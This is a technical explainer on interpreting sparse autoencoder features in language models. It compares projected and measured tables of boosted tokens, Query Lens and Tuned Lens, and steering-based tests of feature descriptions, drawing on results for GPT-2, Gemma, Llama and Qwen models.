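Useful steering strengths seem to be far below this limit. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, fluency collapsed when the push at layer 15 of 32 was about half the typical vector length there. If vector length keeps growing in proportion to the layer number, the same push is only about a quarter as long as the final vector. If later layers did not respond to the push, the normalised vector would keep a component of about 0.97 along the original, so the final normalisation would have erased little of the context when the model began producing gibberish.

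### What the later layers add

The indirect effect comes from the attention and MLP blocks after the steered layer. Each block takes a vector x and returns x + R(x), where R(x) is what the block writes to the residual stream. If we change x by a small amount δ, the output changes by δ + Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian of R, the matrix that gives the change in each coordinate of R(x) per unit change in each coordinate of x. The block therefore multiplies the change by I + J, where the identity matrix I passes the change on unaltered and J adds the block's response.

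A feature at layer l of a model with L layers passes through all the later blocks in turn. Lee and colleagues multiply these factors together in their Query Lens, which gives the change in all the logits y per unit of the feature's activation:

∂y/∂fᵢ = Wᵀ · (I + M_L)(I + A_L) ⋯ (I + Mₗ₊₁)(I + Aₗ₊₁) · dᵢ

The formula runs from right to left, starting with the decoder direction dᵢ. The factor I + Aₗ₊₁ adds the response of the next layer's attention block, and I + Mₗ₊₁ then adds the response of that layer's MLP block to the result. The same two steps repeat for each layer up to L. The transposed unembedding matrix, Wᵀ, then turns the accumulated change into one number per token. The formula omits the normalisation steps.

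Later layers can change which token a push boosts most. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, the unembedding column for "bridge" is (1, 0), the column for "hill" is (0, 1), and the decoder direction is (1, 0). Projecting the direction straight through the unembedding matrix gives "bridge" a gain of 1 and "hill" a gain of 0. But if a later MLP block adds 2 units to the second coordinate for every unit in the first, the change that reaches the unembedding matrix is (1, 2), and "hill" gains twice as much as "bridge".

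Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every route the push can take through the model. For a feature at the sixth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, six layers follow, each with an attention block and an MLP block. Each of these 12 blocks can pass the change on or respond to it, giving 2¹² = 4,096 routes. The projected table keeps only the route on which every block passes the change on unchanged, which is the I in each factor. Calculating the full product still takes only about as much compute as running those layers once, because one can carry a single vector forward and update it block by block.

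Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer reads a feature through its own small set of directions, which they call a channel. To test this, they took 1,000 decoder directions from each source layer of GPT-2 Small, computed the later layers' responses, and fitted a linear map for every pair of layers. Maps that ended at the same layer overlapped much more than maps that ended at different layers. But they measured overlap between the spaces in which the responses lie, so the result is good evidence that each layer writes to a characteristic part of the residual stream, which is a weaker claim than that each layer reads from one. To test what each layer reads, one would compare the directions to which the maps respond.

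### Why the prompt and the size of the push matter

A Jacobian contains the slopes at one point, and every prompt puts the model at a different point. For example, an MLP neuron might output its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, and each unit of the push might add 1 to that input. If the input starts at 2, the neuron's output rises by 1 for each unit of the push, but on a prompt where it starts at −3, the slope is zero and the formula gives no response.

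The second prompt also shows why the formula breaks down for large pushes. A push of 10 takes the input from −3 to 7, so the neuron writes 7 units even though the slope at −3 is zero. The formula follows the tangent to the true curve at the unsteered activation, while actual steering follows the curve itself. The formula can also overestimate the effect, because it makes the indirect effect grow in proportion to the strength without limit, while the later layers' output is bounded, as we saw.

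Lee and colleagues measured how much the effect of a push depends on the prompt for 400 features of Gemma 3 1B, a model with 26 layers. For each feature, they computed the vector that reaches the end of the model in many contexts, and divided its variance across contexts by its mean squared length. The result is 0 if the vector is always the same and close to 1 if it mostly varies. It was 0.20 for features at layer 22 and 0.89 for features at layer 7, so at layer 7 the part of the effect shared by all contexts accounts for only about 11% of the mean squared length.

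Researchers address this by averaging over many contexts. Lee and colleagues compute each feature's list from activations on about 33,000 tokens of ordinary text. When they repeated this with three separate samples for GPT-2 Small, about 89% of the tokens that appeared in any of a feature's three lists appeared in all of them. But even a stable average can be a poor guide to a single prompt, and the Gemma figures suggest that this is often the case for early layers.

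*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages the Jacobian itself over a thousand prompts, and over the effects on both the current position and all later ones, to get one matrix per layer, called the "Jacobian lens". The stated reason for averaging is that a single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how the model is using the concept in that context. The paper mainly applies this matrix to whole activations, but one could multiply it by a decoder direction to get a token list that includes the average indirect effect. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's results were noisy and mostly uninterpretable, which fits the high variance that Lee and colleagues found at layer 7.

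It is harder to establish how large a push can be before the linear approximation fails. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that small linear models capture the local response to an added vector increasingly well as language models get larger. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) searched three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for the steering directions along which behaviour curves most strongly. Tiny steps along these directions can cause large, erratic changes that depend on the input, and steering along them moved behaviour the wrong way in 53% to 100% of cases. The two results are compatible because the second paper deliberately searched for the worst directions. A decoder direction probably lies between these extremes, but neither paper measures where.

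### How well the formulas predict the promoted tokens

Lee and colleagues tested whether including the indirect effect gives better lists. They used GPT-2 Small, two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-1.7B. The SAEs were public, with about 32,000 features for GPT-2 and Qwen and 65,000 for Gemma. They sampled 100 features at random from every layer of GPT-2 and from four layers of each of the other models.

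For each feature, they steered the model on 100 neutral prefixes, such as "Findings show that", by clamping the feature at two strengths. They chose the strengths to give KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5 from the ordinary next-token distribution. They then measured how far each token rose in the model's ranking of next tokens, averaged this over prefixes and strengths, and kept the 25 tokens that rose the most. A method's output score is the share of these 25 tokens that also appear in the method's top 25.

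Besides the projected table and Query Lens, the comparison included the Tuned Lens. This older method learns a linear map for each layer, plus a constant, that turns the layer's residual stream vector into an estimate of the final one. Lee and colleagues applied the map to the decoder direction before multiplying by the unembedding matrix. The average output scores were:

| Model | Projected table | Tuned Lens | Query Lens | Query Lens, tokens out of 25 |
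|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 2.3 |

Query Lens has the highest score for every model. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 270M, its advantage over the projected table clearly exceeds the statistical uncertainty. For the other two models, the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Since every method was evaluated on the same features, comparing scores feature by feature would be a better test of the advantage than comparing averages.

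On ordinary text, the Tuned Lens's maps brought predictions from intermediate layers closer to the model's final output than the logit lens did, cutting the KL divergence by 42% to 76% in these four models. But its token lists for features were no better than the projected tables. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because the maps learned from whole residual stream vectors, which combine many active features, and a single decoder direction looks quite different. The training objective may matter too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the Tuned Lens mainly estimates which token the model is likely to predict next, whereas a Jacobian describes how a representation influences the output. A map can make good estimates using correlations that are little help in predicting what happens when someone adds a vector.

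Even Query Lens, the best of the methods, finds only about two to four of the 25 tokens that steering promotes. This is still far better than chance, since a random list from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would score 0.05%. On the larger Gemma 3 4B, Query Lens scored 7.0% with an SAE of 16,000 features. With an SAE of 65,000 features it scored 3.5%, which is less than one token in 25.

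The linear approximation explains at most part of the gap. Lee and colleagues also made lists without a linear formula, by clamping features in the full model and taking the difference in logits, and in these four models those lists scored no higher than Query Lens. Part of the gap may come from the texts, because these lists and Query Lens both used ordinary passages, while the target list used short neutral prefixes. Part may also come from how tokens are ranked. A token already near the top can barely climb, while one in the crowded middle of the ranking can pass thousands of others with a modest gain in its logit.

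The averages also hide a strong trend across layers. Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the formula on the same 400 Gemma 3 1B features, which come from an SAE with 16,000 features. The first version includes only the direct route, as the projected table does. The second adds the routes on which exactly one later block responds, and the third, the full Query Lens, includes all routes.

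| Layer | Direct route only | At most one block responds | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

At layer 7, the projected table gets only one token right for every four features, so it's close to useless as a list of what steering promotes. Including the indirect effect raises the score more than fourfold, but still only to about one token per feature. At layer 22, where few blocks remain, the projected table does slightly better than the alternatives. According to Lee and colleagues, each extra route captures some of the true response but also adds variation between contexts, and near the output the variation outweighs the gain. The differences at layers 17 and 22 are small given samples of 100 features each, so the exact crossover point is uncertain. Choosing the best version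 for each feature with hindsight would raise the score at layer 22 only to 21%, or about five tokens.

Lists that include the indirect effect look more meaningful. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to rate from 0 to 10 how well each list fitted a single theme, and the average for Qwen was 5.1 for projected tables and 7.0 for Query Lens. They mention one feature whose projected table consisted of random symbols and whose Query Lens list was about food. But the Qwen lists, which had the most coherent themes of the four models, contained only 2.3 of the 25 promoted tokens on average, so a list can have an obvious theme and still omit most of the tokens that the push promotes.

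## What does a table of boosted tokens measure?

Researchers make boosted-token tables in two ways. A projected table is calculated from the weights alone, so it covers only the direct effect of a feature. A measured table comes from running the model with and without steering, so it also includes how the later layers respond. The two look alike, but a token near the top of one can be absent from the other.

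### How to make a projected table

To make a projected table, we take the feature's decoder direction, pass it through the model's final normalisation, multiply the result by the unembedding matrix and sort the tokens by score. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) calls this method VocabProj and keeps the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

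The normalisation step can change the order of the tokens because it multiplies each coordinate of the direction by a learned weight. It also divides the direction by its length, but that scales every score equally. Suppose the direction is (1, 1), the column for "hill" is (1, 0) and the column for "bridge" is (0, 1.5). Without the weights, "bridge" scores 1.5 and "hill" scores 1. With weights of 2 and 1, the direction becomes (2, 1), so "hill" scores 2 and "bridge" still scores 1.5. Anyone who skips the normalisation therefore needs an unembedding matrix that has already been multiplied by these weights.

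Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists ten "positive logits" and ten "negative logits" for each feature. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) explains that such scores form a projected table, so they are calculated without steering the model. Some Neuronpedia pages print the negative scores without a minus sign, so the heading shows more reliably than the number whether a score is negative.

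The logit that a token gains directly from steering is its score times the steering strength, divided by the normalisation scale of the final vector. The table leaves out the strength and the scale, so its scores are not the gains in any particular run. The unit of a score also depends on the length of the decoder direction. The example code for *SAEDashboard*, a program that produces data for Neuronpedia, first rescales every decoder direction to length one, so a score is a gain per unit of distance in the residual stream. Without the rescaling, it would be a gain per unit of activation. The top score is 1.72 for one feature of Gemma 3 1B and 0.32 for one of Llama 3.1 8B, but the first feature doesn't necessarily have five times the effect.

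### How to make a measured table

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their method for measured tables TokenChange. It has four steps:

1. Take 32 random passages of 32 tokens each from The Pile, a large public collection of text.
2. Run the model on them and record the logit of every vocabulary token at every position.
3. Clamp the feature to a chosen value, run the model on the same passages and record the logits again.
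4. Average each token's change in logit over all 1,024 positions, and keep the 20 largest increases and the 20 largest decreases.

For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this reduces about 51 million logit changes to a list of 40 tokens. The paper's introduction describes TokenChange as tracking changes in probability, but the procedure uses logits, and the two can give very different lists.

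The experimenter chooses the clamping value, and Lee and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 10 when comparing methods. They also tested Zero-Out, which compares the feature's natural activation with an activation of zero. Zero-Out measures what the feature contributes to ordinary text, so it needs text on which the feature is active, whereas TokenChange measures what an artificial activation would do and works on any text. If a later neuron responds only when the feature's activation exceeds 8, clamping the feature to 10 will reveal the neuron's effect, but Zero-Out on a passage where the activation is 4 will not.

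Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe VocabProj as correlative and TokenChange as causal. But VocabProj is more than correlative, because it calculates one part of the causal effect from the weights. Its weakness is that it omits the rest of that effect.

A projected table takes one matrix multiplication per feature, while a measured table takes one steered run per feature, plus an unsteered run that all features can share. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that TokenChange would need about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations for all the MLP neurons of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 4 × 10¹⁶ for collecting texts that activate them. The first figure seems much too low. By their own rule of six operations per parameter and token, 10¹⁴ operations would cover about eight runs of 1,024 tokens, and the model has about 240,000 of these neurons. One run for each would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, some 75 times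 as many as collecting the texts. Measured tables therefore take little compute for a handful of features but a great deal for a whole dictionary.

### Logits, probabilities and ranks

Once we have the model's output with and without steering, we still have to choose what to sort the tokens by. Suppose steering raises the logit of a common token by 1 and that of a rare token by 6, and leaves all other logits unchanged. The common token starts with a probability of 0.20 and the rare one with 0.000001. Raising the logits multiplies the common token's value by e, which gives 0.544, and the rare token's by e⁶ (about 403), which gives 0.0004. The other tokens' combined value stays at about 0.80. The total is now 1.344, and dividing by it gives new probabilities of about 0.40 for the common token and 0.0003 for the rare one.

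The last row of the table gives ranks in an assumed vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The common token moves from second to first, and the rare one from 10,000th to 300th.

| Quantity | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit | +1 | +6 |
| Change in log-probability | +0.70 | +5.70 |
| Change in probability | +0.20 | +0.0003 |
| Change in rank percentile | +0.002 points | +19.4 points |

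Change in probability is the right measure for predicting what the steered model will write next. The common token now appears in about 40 of every 100 continuations instead of 20, while the rare one appears about once in 3,300. But this measure depends heavily on the prompt, because a token that makes no sense after it can gain very little probability, even if the feature strongly favours that token.

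Change in logit shows which tokens the push favours, whether or not they are plausible in that context. It can also give a rough idea of what a stronger push would do. If both gains tripled, to 3 and 18, the rare token would have a probability of 93%.

Change in log-probability shows by what factor a token has become more or less likely. The factor is about 2 for the common token and 300 for the rare one. This measure always ranks tokens in the same order as change in logit, because the softmax subtracts the same amount (here 0.30) from every token's gain. This also holds after averaging over positions. The two measures differ in their zero point. The other tokens' logits did not change, but each of those tokens lost about 26% of its probability.

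A token's change in rank shows how many other tokens it has overtaken. This makes it possible to compare prompts with very different token probabilities, but it favours tokens from the middle of the ranking, as do the lists Lee and colleagues used to score their methods.

### What averaging hides

Ranking tokens by their average logit gain favours tokens that rise a little everywhere over tokens that rise a lot in a few contexts. Suppose a feature raises the logit of a closing bracket by 10 wherever a bracket is open, and has no effect on it elsewhere. If brackets are open at 5% of positions, the average gain is 0.5, so any token that gains a steady 0.6 will rank higher. If a token's logit rises by 3 in half of the contexts and falls by 3 in the other half, its average gain is zero.

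Some features may promote different tokens in different texts. For example, a feature could mark a person's name so that a later attention head can copy it. Steering would then make "Anna" more likely in one passage and "Omar" more likely in another. Neither name would become much more likely on average across texts, although the feature has the same function in each.

A measured table also depends on the choice of texts. Neuronpedia reports that a Gemma 3 1B feature labeled "negation" is active on 0.3% of tokens. At that rate, it would be active at about three of TokenChange's 1,024 positions. A measured table for such a feature therefore shows almost entirely the effect of forcing it on where it would normally be off. That effect is relevant to steering, but it may not describe the feature's ordinary role well.

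Predictions within a passage also differ in how many steered positions they depend on. If the clamp acts at every position, the first prediction depends on one steered position and the last on 32. The average therefore mixes the effect of steering one position with the combined effect of steering many, which reaches later predictions through attention. It would help to record the share of positions at which each token rose, and to make separate tables for passages where the feature is naturally active.

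### What happens after the next token

A next-token table lists the tokens that steering makes more likely immediately, but the important change in a steered answer often comes later. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, steering made the model answer "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure. The answer can begin with "I am" with or without steering, so a table for the first token could show no sign of the change.

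Even when a feature acts on the next token, that token need not name the feature's topic. Neuronpedia labels one feature "documentation links and related topics". Its positive list includes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", while "documentation" is on its negative list. This makes sense if the feature is active just after the model has read the word "documentation", when a heading is more likely to come next than the same word again. Someone who expected the boosted tokens to name the feature's topic would conclude that the feature suppresses that topic.

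A table of boosted tokens is also harder to interpret when the vocabulary splits words into several tokens. The top three tokens of the "negation" feature are "tingham", "withstanding" and "orious", which look meaningless on their own. After "not", they complete "Nottingham", "notwithstanding" and "notorious". Another token in the top ten, "necessarily", can also follow "not", so the list fits the label well once we consider the preceding word. The same approach helps with a Llama feature on Neuronpedia that promotes "-negative", "IntegerField", "_INFINITY" and "-sum". All of these can follow "positive", although the list alone can't establish that the feature is about that word.

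When a word is split near its start, the table may show only a first piece that hundreds of other words share. This might also explain why the strongest steering in the Eiffel Tower experiment produced strings of "E", because that letter may be the first piece of "Eiffel" in Llama's vocabulary.

Other effects pass through attention and may never favour a fixed set of tokens. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and takes information from the positions that match best. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply a feature's decoder direction by the query and key matrices of each head in the next layer. The query product shows how the feature changes which positions its own position attends to, and the key product shows how it changes the attention from later positions to its own. A feature can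 have a precise effect on attention even when its projected table is meaningless. A measured table includes some of these effects if the clamp also acts on earlier positions, but it doesn't separate them from the clamp's other effects.

### The shape of the whole ranking

A top-ten list discards nearly all the scores. Bloom and Lin looked at the full distribution instead, for SAE features at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. For most features the projected scores form roughly a bell curve, with a few outliers that are often related words. They summarised each curve with three statistics. The standard deviation σ measures the spread. For scores w with mean μ, the other two are

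skewness = average of ((w − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((w − μ)/σ)⁴

Skewness is zero for a symmetrical distribution and positive if the long tail is on the right. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if there are more extreme values. For example, suppose 50,000 tokens have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. Moving 50 of them up to a score of 10 raises the standard deviation by only 5%, but it raises the skewness from 0 to about 0.8 and the kurtosis from 3 to about 10.7. At the other extreme, if half of the tokens score +1 and half score −1, the kurtosis is 1.

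Bloom and Lin used these statistics to describe several types of feature:

- Partition features split the vocabulary roughly in half, usually by whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter. Their scores have a wide spread and low kurtosis, and in the clearest cases form two humps.
- Suppression features have negative skewness and low kurtosis, and seem to push a set of tokens down. Bloom and Lin weren't sure that a clear boundary separates them from partition features.
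- Prediction features have high positive skewness and promote a recognisable class, such as digits, words in capitals or verbs in a particular form.
- Local context features have very high kurtosis and a small spread. They promote a few specific tokens, often a closing bracket or quotation mark.

A short list of boosted tokens can miss what a partition feature does. The function of feature 4467 wasn't obvious from its Neuronpedia page. Bloom and Lin divided its scores by whether the token begins with a space and found that it promoted tokens that don't. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 17,000 such tokens, so a list of ten covers less than 0.1% of them and could easily suggest a narrower theme.

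To search for such classes automatically, they borrowed a test from genetics. The test takes a set of tokens, such as all tokens in capitals, and goes through the feature's ranking from the top, keeping a running sum that rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it. In the simplest version, the increases are equal and add up to one, and the decreases are equal and cancel them. If a vocabulary has ten tokens and the set's two members rank first and third, the sum rises to 0.5, falls to 0.375 and then peaks at 0.875. If they rank fourth and ninth, it never goes above 0.125. A high peak means that the members are concentrated near the top of the ranking, even if none of them is in the top ten.

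The highest score in the study went to feature 5382, for verbs ending in "-ing". The automatic tagger that built the set had also counted "Viking", "Ring" and "String" as verbs. The feature did not promote those words, so it fitted the intended class better than the set did. The set of common boys' names was misleading for feature 2896, which scored highly on it but seems to concern gender more than names. The feature's most promoted tokens included titles such as "Mr", its negative list was full of words related to women, and it was often active on punctuation after "he" or "his".

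The test finds only classes that someone thought of in advance. Bloom and Lin set no threshold for a significant score and did not correct for the number of tests. Testing five sets on 5,000 features takes 25,000 tests, and about 1,250 of those would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Bloom and Lin presented the method as exploratory and warned that the scores cover only the direct effect.

They left open how many features have a projected table with a clear theme. Liu and Deng have since tried to count them in newer models. They required a feature's top ten tokens to be similar both in spelling and in the model's embeddings, and its scores to be concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed. These shares depend on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so at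 most half of that layer's features could pass. The spelling criterion also excludes themes whose words are spelled very differently.

They then checked whether removing the feature from a real run changes the top token's logit. For 100 passing features in each sampled layer of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they set the activation to zero on the text that activated the feature most. For comparison, they also removed a failing feature of matched size that was active at the same position. Removing the passing feature changed its top token's logit by more in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for passing features and 0.02 to 0.13 for failing ones. So for tables with a clear theme, the top token's logit usually depends on the feature. The comparison ignored the direction of the change and didn't test the other nine tokens.

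### Tokens at the top for the wrong reasons

Every projected table has a top ten, even if the direction is random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and normally distributed scores, the highest score would be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean and the tenth about 3.7, a ratio of roughly 1.2. Neuronpedia lists a feature whose top ten include "IRT", "Href" and "797", with scores that fall only from 0.08 to 0.07, about what chance would produce. For the Llama feature that promotes "-negative", the top scores fall from 0.32 to 0.21 within four tokens, which is much harder to explain as noise.

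A token's score also depends on the length of its column in the unembedding matrix. If the direction has length 1, the score is the column's length times the cosine of the angle between the column and the direction. A token whose column has length 3 and a cosine of 0.2 scores 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 scored by a token whose column has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. A rare token with an unusually long column can therefore appear in the tables of many unrelated features.

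Ranking by cosine removes this advantage but can favor tokens close to the average embedding. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* (2024) ranked the tokens of an early Gemma model by the angle between their embeddings and a feature's direction. The same hundred or so tokens, those closest to the average embedding, came out on top for almost any direction. Dividing each token's distance from the feature by its distance from the average removed most of these tokens from the top, but the user had to adjust the formula from feature to feature. A simpler check for any kind of table is to count how often each token appears across all features and distrust those that appear for nearly every one.

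Some listed tokens practically never occur in text. The fourth token of the "negation" feature is a placeholder reserved for future use in Gemma's vocabulary. Training does little to determine the placeholder's column in the unembedding matrix, so its high score probably means nothing. This is another case where changes in logit and in probability differ, since the placeholder will remain almost impossible even after a large increase in its logit.

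In models that use one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them at the end, such as GPT-2 and Gemma 2, a neat table from an early layer may list what the feature detects rather than what it promotes. If an early feature detects the token "ice", its decoder direction may resemble the entry for "ice" in that matrix. Its projected table will then list "ice" and its variants even if the feature only records that the word has appeared. Liu and Deng's results fit this explanation. In Gemma 2, the share of features with a clear theme is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has two separate matrices, the share starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer.

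### When the fitting text changes the list

A plain projected table uses no text, so it doesn't depend on a choice of corpus. Methods that try to include the indirect effect do depend on one, because they use a sample of text to estimate how later layers transform a vector. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, tested how much that choice matters. They fitted pairs of Jacobian lenses, which average the later layers' response over many texts, using 100 English texts for one lens and 100 Chinese texts for the other. They applied both lenses to the same activations from 80 prompts and compared the top tokens.

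In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses disagreed on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, while two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80%. Tripling the number of texts made little difference, so the gap isn't just sampling noise. The change of script alone doesn't explain it either, since English and German share a script and their lenses still disagreed on 27% to 87%.

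These experiments decoded whole activations, so the percentages may not apply to decoder directions. But the same kind of problem could affect any table that relies on sample texts, including a measured one. Lee and colleagues' Query Lens lists for GPT-2 Small were largely stable across samples of text, but the Ministral results suggest that agreement between samples of one corpus is weak evidence that a different corpus would give the same list.

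Some of the disagreements between the English and Chinese lenses are only in wording. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. To find such cases, He and colleagues trained an SAE on the unembedding matrix to split each token's column into components that it shares with related tokens. They then checked which component contributed most to each lens's top token. Where the lenses disagreed, the same component contributed most to both top tokens in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral. In the remaining cases, the choice of text changed more than the wording.

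The same decomposition can separate the senses of a word. "Bug" has a single column in the unembedding matrix, whether it means an insect or a software fault, so reducing an activation to the token "bug" loses information about which sense is meant. With Qwen3.5-9B, He and colleagues recovered that information from the activation. They identified the sense of an ambiguous word in a passage with 92% accuracy by adding up just eight components per sense, compared with 41% after they shuffled the training labels.

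## Do the promoted tokens match what activates the feature?

One feature that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but steering with it makes words about war more likely. Someone labelling the feature would call it "business competition" if they saw only the activating texts, or "war" if they saw only the promoted tokens. The two labels are related, because people write about trade wars, bidding wars and culture wars. The feature seems to promote the idea of war in texts about business and social conflict.

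So a label and a token list can disagree without either being wrong. To find out how often they agree, Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned each kind of evidence into a short description, then tested every description against both what activates the feature and how the feature affects the model's output.

### How to test a description

The researchers randomly sampled SAE features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B (4,160 features), Llama 3.1 8B (2,560) and GPT-2 Small (2,880). The SAEs took either the residual stream or the output of the MLP blocks as input. The researchers also included 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote three descriptions of each feature: a top-context label, one based on the projected table, and one based on a measured table made with the TokenChange recipe.

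The input test checks whether a description predicts what activates the feature. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The researchers recorded the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passed if the average was higher for the first five. A description can therefore pass because of one word in one sentence. For example, if the highest activations are 0, 0, 12, 0 and 0 in the first five sentences and all zero in the other five, the description passes with an average of 2.4 against 0.

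A meaningless description will usually fail this test for an SAE feature, because the feature is inactive on nearly all text and the test ends up comparing zero with zero. A neuron almost always has some activation, so a meaningless description should pass about half the time. We therefore can't compare input pass rates for neurons with those for SAE features.

The output test checks whether a description predicts what steering does. The model continued three openings ("I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:") at four steering strengths, which gave 12 short texts per feature. The researchers chose the strengths to produce KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5, each with a positive and a negative activation. They made two more sets by steering with two randomly chosen features. GPT-4o mini then read the description and all three sets, and picked the set it judged to match. Random guessing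 would be right a third of the time.

For a feature described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", positive steering produced sentences about a contagious epidemic, a restaurant full of flies and an invasion of worms in a barn. The six texts from negative steering were unrelated to these topics. If that is typical, half of each set gives the judge little useful evidence, which may be one reason the pass rates below are modest. The judge also had instructions to look for the description's literal words as well as its themes, which may favour descriptions that come from token lists.

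Three graduate students did the same task for 100 features, and a statistical comparison supported using the model in place of a human judge.

### Which descriptions predict the effect of steering?

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the output test. The last column gives the approximate 95% confidence interval for each row's figures.

| Features | Top-context label | Projected table | Measured table | Best combination | Interval |
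|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 66.9 | ±2.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 49.9 | ±2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 75.4 | ±2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 55.5 | ±2.9 |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 | ±2.3 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 40.9 | ±2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 44.6 | ±1.9 |

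For Gemma's residual stream features, the projected table predicted the effect of steering better than the label did, with a pass rate of 56.5% against 49.2%. The gap is larger when we allow for guessing. If the judge either recognises the right set or guesses blindly, it recognised the set for about 35% of features with the table and about 24% with the label, so most descriptions of either kind did not let it recognise the effect.

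Token-based descriptions didn't always beat top-context labels on the output test, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that they did for all models and feature types. In their own results for Llama's residual stream features, the label scored almost eight points higher than the projected table and about the same as the measured one. For GPT-2's residual stream features, the three methods were within the margin of error of each other.

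Projected tables may do badly in Llama because the figures average over all 32 layers. The researchers found that these tables predict effects worse in early layers, where few Llama features have a table with a clear theme. Measured tables include the response of later layers and do better. They matched or beat the labels in every row except GPT-2's residual stream, where they trailed by less than a point.

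All the methods did worse on MLP features than on residual stream features of the same model. For GPT-2's MLP features, the top-context labels were no better than chance. The researchers suggest that MLP blocks change the residual stream only gradually, which would make their features harder to steer with.

On the input test, top-context labels did better than either kind of token list, as one would expect. For Gemma's residual stream features, the labels passed 57% of the time, compared with 50% for projected lists and 45% for measured ones. For GPT-2's MLP features, the labels passed 40% of the time and the token lists about 6%.

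The small gap in Gemma suggests that the tokens a feature promotes often indicate which texts activate it. Part of the reason may be that Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, which can make a feature seem to promote the words it detects. But GPT-2 also shares its matrix, and its projected tables passed the test for only 24% of residual stream features, so the shared matrix can't be the whole explanation.

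### Why do combined descriptions do best?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the evidence either by giving GPT-4o mini the raw material from several methods and asking for one description, or by joining the finished descriptions end to end. For Gemma's residual stream features, joining all three descriptions scored highest on the output test, at 66.9%, and a single description written from the activating texts and the measured table scored highest on the input test, at 67.0%. The neurons were an exception on the output test, where the projected table alone did about as well as any combination.

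Little of the combined description's gain on the output test comes from covering both what activates a feature and what it promotes. In Gemma's residual stream, descriptions written from the two token lists, without any activating texts, passed 63.0% of the time. Adding the activating texts raised this to 64.9%. Combining the activating texts with only the projected table gave 52.0%, worse than the projected table by itself.

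Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having two token lists. Each contains some noise, and a theme that appears in both is probably more reliable than one that appears in only one.

The gain on the input test is harder to explain. For GPT-2's MLP features, the labels passed 39.7% of the time, the projected tables 6.3%, and the descriptions written from both sources 51.2%. Choosing the better of the label and the table for each feature would give at most 46.0%, and only if the two never passed on the same feature.

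By comparing the two sources, GPT-4o mini may have found themes that it could not find in either one alone. But the combined descriptions also came from a different prompt, which explicitly asked what triggers the feature and what the feature then does, and the researchers acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the prompt. A fairer comparison would use that prompt with the activating texts alone.

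### Comparing the descriptions by hand

Pass rates don't show how two descriptions of the same feature differ. To examine this, the researchers read the top-context label and the projected-table description for 100 Gemma features, half from MLP SAEs and half from residual stream SAEs, and sorted the pairs into four groups:

- Similar (41%). Both descriptions of one feature, for example, were about genres of storytelling.
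- Composition (23%). The descriptions cover different aspects of the feature and make more sense together. One label was about political events and milestones, while the promoted tokens were about days, weeks and months.
- Abstraction (23%). The promoted tokens express a broader concept than the activating texts.
- Different (13%). The descriptions have no clear relation. One label was about notable places, organisations and events, while the promoted tokens suggested self-reflection and generalisation.

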